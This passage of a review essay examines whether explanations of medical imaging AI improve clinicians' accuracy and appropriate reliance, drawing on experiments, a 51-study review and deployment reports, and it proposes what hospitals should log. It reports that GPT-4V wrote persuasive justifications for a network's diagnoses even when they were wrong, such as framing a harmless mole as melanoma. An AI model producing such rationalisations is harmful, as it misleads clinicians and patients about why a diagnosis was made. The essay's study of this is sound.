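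| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Text | −8.1 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Ranked list | −2.5 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Step-by-step text | +7.2 |

All four heat map results are small gains, and the later figure from lay people is close to the earlier ones from doctors. A small benefit may be real, but in none of these experiments did adding a heat map to a prediction raise accuracy by more than about two points. The results for text explanations vary much more.

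Expertise explains some of the variation in these results. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones showed no significant gain. The lay people and physicians in the skin study fit that pattern. The radiologists who used GPT-4 are an exception, since they averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience and still did best with the longer text. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, also reports a gain in accuracy with explanations modelled on how specialists reason.

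The source of the text probably matters more. In the skin study, one network made the diagnosis and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for it, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. For example, GPT-4V described an unusual but harmless mole in terms of the warning signs of melanoma because the network had called it a melanoma. Text written this way is meant to be plausible and contains no information about how the network reached its answer. GPT-4's step-by-step text came from the same model as the diagnosis and was part of producing it. As Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge, that text may still not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a radiologist at least has a chance of finding the step where the reasoning went wrong.

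What an explanation can add depends on the task. A highlighted region might help a doctor more when she has to find something than when she has to classify a tumour she can already see. The sleep study fits this, but Kayser and colleagues mention a 2023 study of lung nodules in which maps showing the location didn't improve performance. Clinicians' accuracy without AI matters as well, because an AI can mislead those who are usually right far more than those who rarely know the answer.

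The remaining difference between the studies is how often the AI was wrong, which the researchers mostly chose. It was wrong on 12% of the brain scans, 17% of the moles, 25% of the X-rays with boxes or typical examples and 30% of the X-rays in *Fool Me Once?*. An explanation that persuades doctors to follow the AI will therefore look better in the brain-scan study than in *Fool Me Once?*, even if doctors respond to it in the same way. This will be harder to notice with more accurate models. If a model is right 95% of the time, a 20-case experiment will contain one error on average, so a team testing whether an explanation helps doctors catch errors has to add more errors on purpose and report those cases separately.

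## Testing whether clinicians trust the model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong

The accuracy experiments show why researchers should look separately at the cases a model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Many researchers instead ask clinicians how much they trust the model, which is easier but can give misleading answers.

### Stated trust and reliance

Stated trust is what a clinician reports, for instance by rating the sentence "I trust the model" from 1 to 5, while reliance is what she does with the model's advice. A high trust rating is desirable only if the model deserves that trust. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, cite an earlier review for the principle that trust should be "appropriate rather than maximized".

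To measure reliance, researchers count how often clinicians end up agreeing with the model's right predictions and how often with its wrong ones. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases:

| | Agreement when the model is right (80 cases) | Agreement when it is wrong (20 cases) | Total agreement | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 64 (80%) | 8 (40%) | 72 | 76 |
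| With explanation A | 72 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 84 | 80 |
| With explanation B | 72 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 76 | 88 |

Both explanations make the doctors more accurate, but A does so only because they agree with the model more often, whether it is right or wrong. The gap between the two percentages shows how well the doctors tell good advice from bad, and it shrinks from 40 points to 30 with A but grows to 70 with B. If the same doctors used a model that was right in fewer than two-thirds of cases, they would be less accurate with A than with the prediction alone.

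Agreement still overstates reliance, because a doctor may have reached the same diagnosis by herself. A better measure records her answer before she sees the prediction and counts only the cases where the two differ. In Jin and colleagues' study of neurosurgeons reading brain scans, the neurosurgeons at first disagreed with the network in 94 decisions where it was right and 50 where it was wrong. After seeing its prediction, they switched to its answer in 36 of the 94 (38%) and 8 of the 50 (16%). So they could to some extent tell good advice from bad before they saw any heat map, but they rejected most of the corrections they needed.

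For a dose or a percentage, researchers can measure how far the clinician moves towards the advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, use the formula

influence = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A doctor who plans to give 200 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 600 and settles on 300 scores 0.25, because the dose moved a quarter of the way towards the recommendation. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it scores 1. A high score is desirable when the advice is safe but dangerous when it is unsafe, so an average over both kinds of advice is a poor measure of whether doctors trust the model appropriately.

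### The review of 51 imaging studies

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of imaging models. They included 51 studies, with 861 participants in total and a median of ten per study. They rated the risk of bias as high in about 60% of the studies, moderate in 25% and low in 15%. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, so the ratings partly reflect small sample sizes.

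The table shows the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly. "Safety" here means whether clinicians resisted wrong predictions.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Stated trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 24 positive results for trust show that explanations usually make clinicians more comfortable with a model, but not whether that trust was justified.

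The 23 positive results for decisions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because in some of them the effect attributed to the explanation came from the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeon study among the 23, although most of the improvement in that study came from the prediction. Counting studies also gives an experiment with four readers the same weight as one with 35.

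The most relevant evidence is in the bottom row, and there is very little of it. These are the six safety tests:

| Researchers | Participants | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabitza and colleagues (2024) | 16 | Similar past cases | Positive |
| Cabitza and colleagues (2025) | 10 | Evidence for and against a diagnosis | Positive |
| Gallée and colleagues (2024) | 6 | Scores for clinical features, and typical examples | Mixed: more confidence in right and wrong predictions alike |
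| Natali and colleagues (2023) | 16 | Coloured heat maps | No effect |
| Bergomi and colleagues (2025) | 10 | Several formats, including SHAP | Negative: clinicians followed 86% of predictions |
| Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) | 28 | Increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer | Negative: accuracy fell as detail increased |

That makes 86 participants in all, fewer than some single experiments on accuracy have had. The 86% figure is also hard to interpret, because Ud Din and colleagues give it once as the rate of following the AI's predictions in general and once as the rate of following deliberately wrong ones. A rate that high could be sensible for all predictions if the AI is usually right, but it would be alarming for wrong ones.

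A larger experiment fell outside the review because the researchers had designed its explanations by hand. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions on mammograms from 92 radiologists. Heat maps, with or without numerical descriptions, did not reduce the radiologists' over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Because the maps were handmade, a faulty explainer can't account for this result.

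### Examples and clinical concepts

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that two less common types of explanation look more promising than heat maps. Example-based explanations, which appear in 11 of the studies, show the clinician past cases or counterfactuals, in which a generative model alters the patient's own scan until the prediction changes. Concept-based explanations, which appear in six, express the model's reasoning in terms of clinical features that doctors already use.

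An experiment by Mertes and colleagues (2022) has been called the strongest evidence for explaining predictions with examples. The researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images, LIME explanations or heat maps produced by passing the prediction backwards through the network. They had calculated the necessary sample size in advance, which is rare in this field. The counterfactual group reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction than the other two groups.

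But the 118 participants were not medical experts. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge this, yet still count them among their 861 "clinicians", so the true number is at most 743. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, and it measured trust with a questionnaire. It shows that lay people prefer counterfactuals to two kinds of heat map, which is useful for designing patient information but is weak evidence about doctors' reliance on the model.

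The largest study of concept-based explanations involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who used a model for pregnancy ultrasound scans. Bashir and colleagues (2025) explained the model's output through anatomical landmarks and image quality, and the clinicians found the explanations useful in roughly three-quarters of cases. These judgments are again opinions, although the clinicians formed them in a realistic setting.

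Three studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison between concept-based explanations and attribution heat maps. In one, ten radiologists rated the heat maps poorly and reported little trust in them, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. A companion study found that such maps did not help radiologists detect lesions. In the third, seven readers used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts. They reported better understanding and trust, and they scored the lesions more accurately. The studies used different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the difference.

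Ud Din and colleagues suggest that examples work because doctors must actively compare cases instead of glancing at a highlighted region. This is plausible, but doctors can also accept the first similar-looking image they see. The six clinicians in Gallée and colleagues' study became more confident in wrong predictions when they saw typical examples or scores for clinical features. Similar images also made wrong predictions slightly more harmful to the judgments of the lay people assessing moles.

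### What clinicians report and what they do

Nagendran and colleagues compared doctors' opinions of AI explanations with where the doctors looked. They put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation room with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. A screen then showed a recommendation supposedly from an AI, along with four explanations, and the doctor could change the doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made some unsafe. Eye-tracking glasses recorded the doctors' gaze.

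The doctors looked at the AI screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) against 704 for safe recommendations. They had apparently noticed that something was wrong. If the explanations helped them work out what it was, the doctors should also have looked at the explanations clearly more often. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, but 19 doctors were too few to confirm this difference. A short look may be enough to understand a simple chart, so the result doesn't prove that the explanations were useless.

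Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average. Their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar gap among 27 ophthalmologists, where a test showed that the doctors often overestimated how well they understood an explanation.

Explanations can also make doctors distrust a good model. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that detects a group of inherited muscle diseases on MRI. The network combines views of the whole image and of local details, and uses attention to weight image regions. Its AUC was 0.997 in cross-validation, with each patient's images kept in a single fold. Seven radiologists then assessed five of its attention maps. Five of the radiologists said they distrusted the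 model, and the other two said they tended to distrust it.

One radiologist objected to "too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest", and none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. The radiologists were probably right. When the researchers blurred the regions the maps ranked highest, the network's output changed about as much as when they blurred the lowest-ranked ones, so the test did not show that the maps reflected what the network relied on. The diagnoses were still very accurate, at least on data from the same collection. A hospital that added these maps to encourage adoption might instead make clinicians less willing to use the model.

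The study had no group that saw the diagnoses without the maps, so it can't show how much the maps reduced trust. The trust question also came right after a detailed critique of the maps, so some radiologists may have answered with the maps in mind.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports the opposite mistake, trusting the model when it is wrong. The survey's 33 participants, described as physicians although 15% were medical students, assessed chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation and with none. For each kind, they saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Although 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis, half trusted the incorrect diagnoses across all the methods.

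Participants gave the highest ratings to a box around the abnormality combined with a written report, which scored 4.18 out of 5 for being understandable. Even so, 32% of their diagnoses with that combination were false and another 20% were partly false. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses and scored 2.73 for being understandable, below the 3.24 for a diagnosis with no explanation.

The ranking of methods by false diagnoses isn't reliable, because each method had only one wrong prediction, and a single difficult X-ray could change the order. Wagner and Schlippe also don't report how often the participants would have been wrong without the AI, so some of the false diagnoses may have been the participants' own mistakes. Only 12% of the participants were radiologists. The survey does show that people can like an explanation and still make many wrong diagnoses when they see it.

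SHAP charts may have the same problem. Clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' comparison preferred SHAP in 58% of cases, and the 86% compliance rate comes from the same study. In Kelly and colleagues' study, psychologists at a Danish online clinic tried a model that suggests which of four treatment programmes suits a patient. They liked seeing the model's reasons as scores resembling those of their usual questionnaires. Neither result shows that clinicians rely on attributions more wisely when they are written in clinical language. To test that, researchers could show the same attributions to one group as a SHAP chart and to another as a clinical sentence, then compare how often each group switches to the model's right and wrong predictions.

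### Use on the ward

Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 physicians in an emergency department saw Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses, but the source paper, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020), describes something rather different.

The network estimated the probability of pneumonia at every pixel, and the maps displayed those estimates, so unlike Grad-CAM maps, they showed the prediction itself. Carlile and colleagues chose a map over a single number so that physicians would still interpret the X-ray for themselves. They surveyed 24 senior physicians and 21 trainees at two hospitals in California during the first wave of COVID-19 and collected 202 responses about individual X-rays, but they did not measure whether diagnoses changed.

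In 41 of the 202 responses (20%), physicians said the map had contributed to their decisions. Twelve of these mentioned the treatment plan, 11 mentioned further tests and six mentioned the final diagnosis. Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the map, and that some were positive. These are self-reports from a voluntary survey, so they don't prove a benefit, but they contradict the claim that nothing changed. The study can't show whether an explanation affects reliance on the model, because nobody received a prediction without the map.

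The review classes only four of its 51 studies as real or nearly real clinical use. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose study is among the other 47, reported that grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres was significantly better with a model that explained its output in real time.

How much clinicians should trust a model also depends on how well it works in the hospital, which can be much worse than its published accuracy suggests. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray*, installed a model for detecting COVID-19 at 12 hospitals in Minnesota. (A different Sun and colleagues matched patches of tissue slides to pathology terms.) The model's AUC was above 0.95 on public X-ray collections, 0.80 on later X-rays from the same hospital system, and 0.70 in live use.

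In live use, half of the infected patients scored 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Mild COVID-19 often shows little or nothing on an X-ray, so a low score was poor evidence that a patient was healthy. *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial* (Morton, 2022) reports that the model was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 67.8% and 68.6% for two experienced radiologists. The system also produced heat maps during live use. A doctor who had heard about the 0.95 and saw a sensible-looking map would have had two reasons to trust the model too much.

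Positive results also became less reliable, even though the AUC didn't change. In the first week, 20.4% of the X-rays came from infected patients, but from January to March 2021 only 4.8% did. Suppose a threshold catches 60% of infections and wrongly flags 30% of uninfected patients. About one flag in three would have been correct in the first week, compared with about one in eleven in the later period.

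Other models have done better in live use. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* reports an AUC of 0.95 at a national COVID-19 screening facility. That model had an easier task, because it detected pneumonia that radiologists can see and was scored against the readings of two senior radiologists. The Minnesota model predicted the result of a laboratory test for the virus, which is harder because an infection may leave no trace on the image.

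Doctors who regularly use a model may learn which of its outputs to believe. In the interview study *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, many doctors valued the model's "normal" results because they could discharge patients sooner. Some were more cautious about "abnormal" results because the model was set to miss as little as possible, which caused many false alarms. They preferred to wait for the radiologist, although they found the heat maps useful for locating a single abnormality. This seems a reasonable way to use such a model, but interviews can't measure how often the doctors accepted a "normal" result that was wrong.

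How much doctors use a model varies by specialty too. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, radiologists said they used the AI's results for 82.5% of the chest X-rays they dealt with in a day, and other doctors for 45.9%. Most radiologists preferred a grey heat map, while most other doctors preferred a coloured one.

### Remedies for over-reliance

The simplest remedy is to have the doctor record a diagnosis before the prediction appears, so that she first judges the scan without being influenced by it. This isn't enough by itself. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study answered first, but still abandoned 8 of their 50 correct answers after seeing wrong predictions. The experiment had no group that saw the prediction from the start, so it can't show whether deciding first prevented further errors. The extra step also takes time, and most of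 the sleep specialists in Kraft and colleagues' study preferred to have the AI from the beginning.

Having doctors decide before they see the AI's output is still worth considering because it creates the record needed to measure how much they rely on the AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* uses this order in a survey with 20 cases. The doctor first says whether the X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and can order a CT scan if unsure. The AI's marking then appears, and the doctor says whether it changed the decision about the CT. A hospital could build two similar questions into its software.

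A second approach is to present arguments both for and against a diagnosis, which Cabitza and colleagues call a "judicial" protocol. According to Ud Din and colleagues, it improved both accuracy and the match between trust and performance, compared with showing a single prediction. The result is encouraging but preliminary, since there were only ten participants. The quality of the two arguments probably matters a lot. GPT-4V wrote persuasive justifications for wrong diagnoses in the skin experiment, and a well-written argument for the wrong diagnosis could mislead a doctor here too.

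In Cabitza and colleagues' other successful test, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with the clearest benefit for specialists. The gain is small, and the same group produced both of the positive safety results in the review, so other teams need to repeat them. A hospital that tries this should also include similar-looking cases with a diagnosis other than the one the model predicted, so that the doctor doesn't see only supporting evidence.

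The evidence on showing clinicians the model's uncertainty is more varied. Kelly and colleagues interviewed psychologists, who liked a chart of how widely the model's estimate might vary because it matched their own sense that many cases are ambiguous. Radiologists judging suspicious breast lesions became more accurate when they saw a certainty figure with the heat map. But clinicians can't use an uncertainty score to catch errors that the model makes with high confidence.

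Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, tested this with five medical experts and nine images of blood cells. The model was wrong on six of the images, and its uncertainty score was low for three of those six. The experts saw the score with every prediction but still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed more often without the score.

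The researchers then showed which parts of the input had caused the uncertainty. Their method tries to reconstruct the patient's data from the network's internal summary. An input adds to the uncertainty if the method reconstructs it incorrectly and the prediction depends on it. In a separate example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, and most of the uncertainty came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist said, "We must know how much he smokes." Knowing the source of the uncertainty is more useful than a bare score because the doctor can then ask the patient for the missing detail.

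For the blood cells, the added explanation raised the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones that the model had marked as uncertain. For wrong predictions made with high certainty, the effect was mixed, and the experts' confidence rose in four responses. Explaining uncertainty therefore seems to help most when the score already indicates that a prediction is uncertain. Finding the model's confident errors still requires an independent opinion or a later test.

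### What to log after launch

A trial before launch can include extra errors on purpose, but a hospital has to wait for real ones. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, 1,000 patients produce 50 errors. If doctors would have got half of those right by themselves, that leaves only 25 chances to see whether the model misled them. The software should therefore record the necessary details from the first day:

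1. **The prediction as the doctor saw it**, with the probability, the threshold, the explanation and the version of the model. Include the scans it could not process. Carlile and colleagues' network analysed 1,855 of 1,960 X-rays, and the missing ones may not be typical.
2. **The doctor's answer before and after the prediction.** If asking every time would slow the work too much, ask in a random sample of cases.
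3. **The true diagnosis**, from a biopsy, a laboratory test or later follow-up. Sun and colleagues checked every patient's record by hand to confirm the COVID-19 result. The doctor's final diagnosis can't serve as the truth, because the model may have influenced it.
4. **A random sample of cases where the doctor and the model agreed.** Hospitals tend to investigate disagreements, but if both missed a tumour, there is no disagreement to investigate.
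5. **Switching rates**, separately for right and wrong predictions. If doctors switch more often to both, they have become more trusting, not more discerning.
6. **Whether the doctor opened the explanation**, and whether the switching rates differ when she did. Doctors open explanations more often for difficult cases, so a fair comparison requires the hospital to hide the explanation in some cases at random.
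7. **AUC, calibration and the share of patients with the disease, over time.** Sun and colleagues divided 11 weeks of live use into four periods and found AUCs of 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, with no clear decline.
8. **The same figures for different groups of patients.** In Minnesota the AUC was 0.94 for Asian patients and lower for white patients. A small group can produce such a difference by chance, so the hospital should report the margin of error too.

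Someone also has to decide in advance which results would lead the hospital to change the threshold, retrain staff or switch the model off. Doctors should see these results too. The psychologists in Kelly and colleagues' study asked for continuing evaluation data before they would trust a model. Giving doctors a monthly count of the model's errors in their own clinic would be a better basis for trust than showing them more heat maps.
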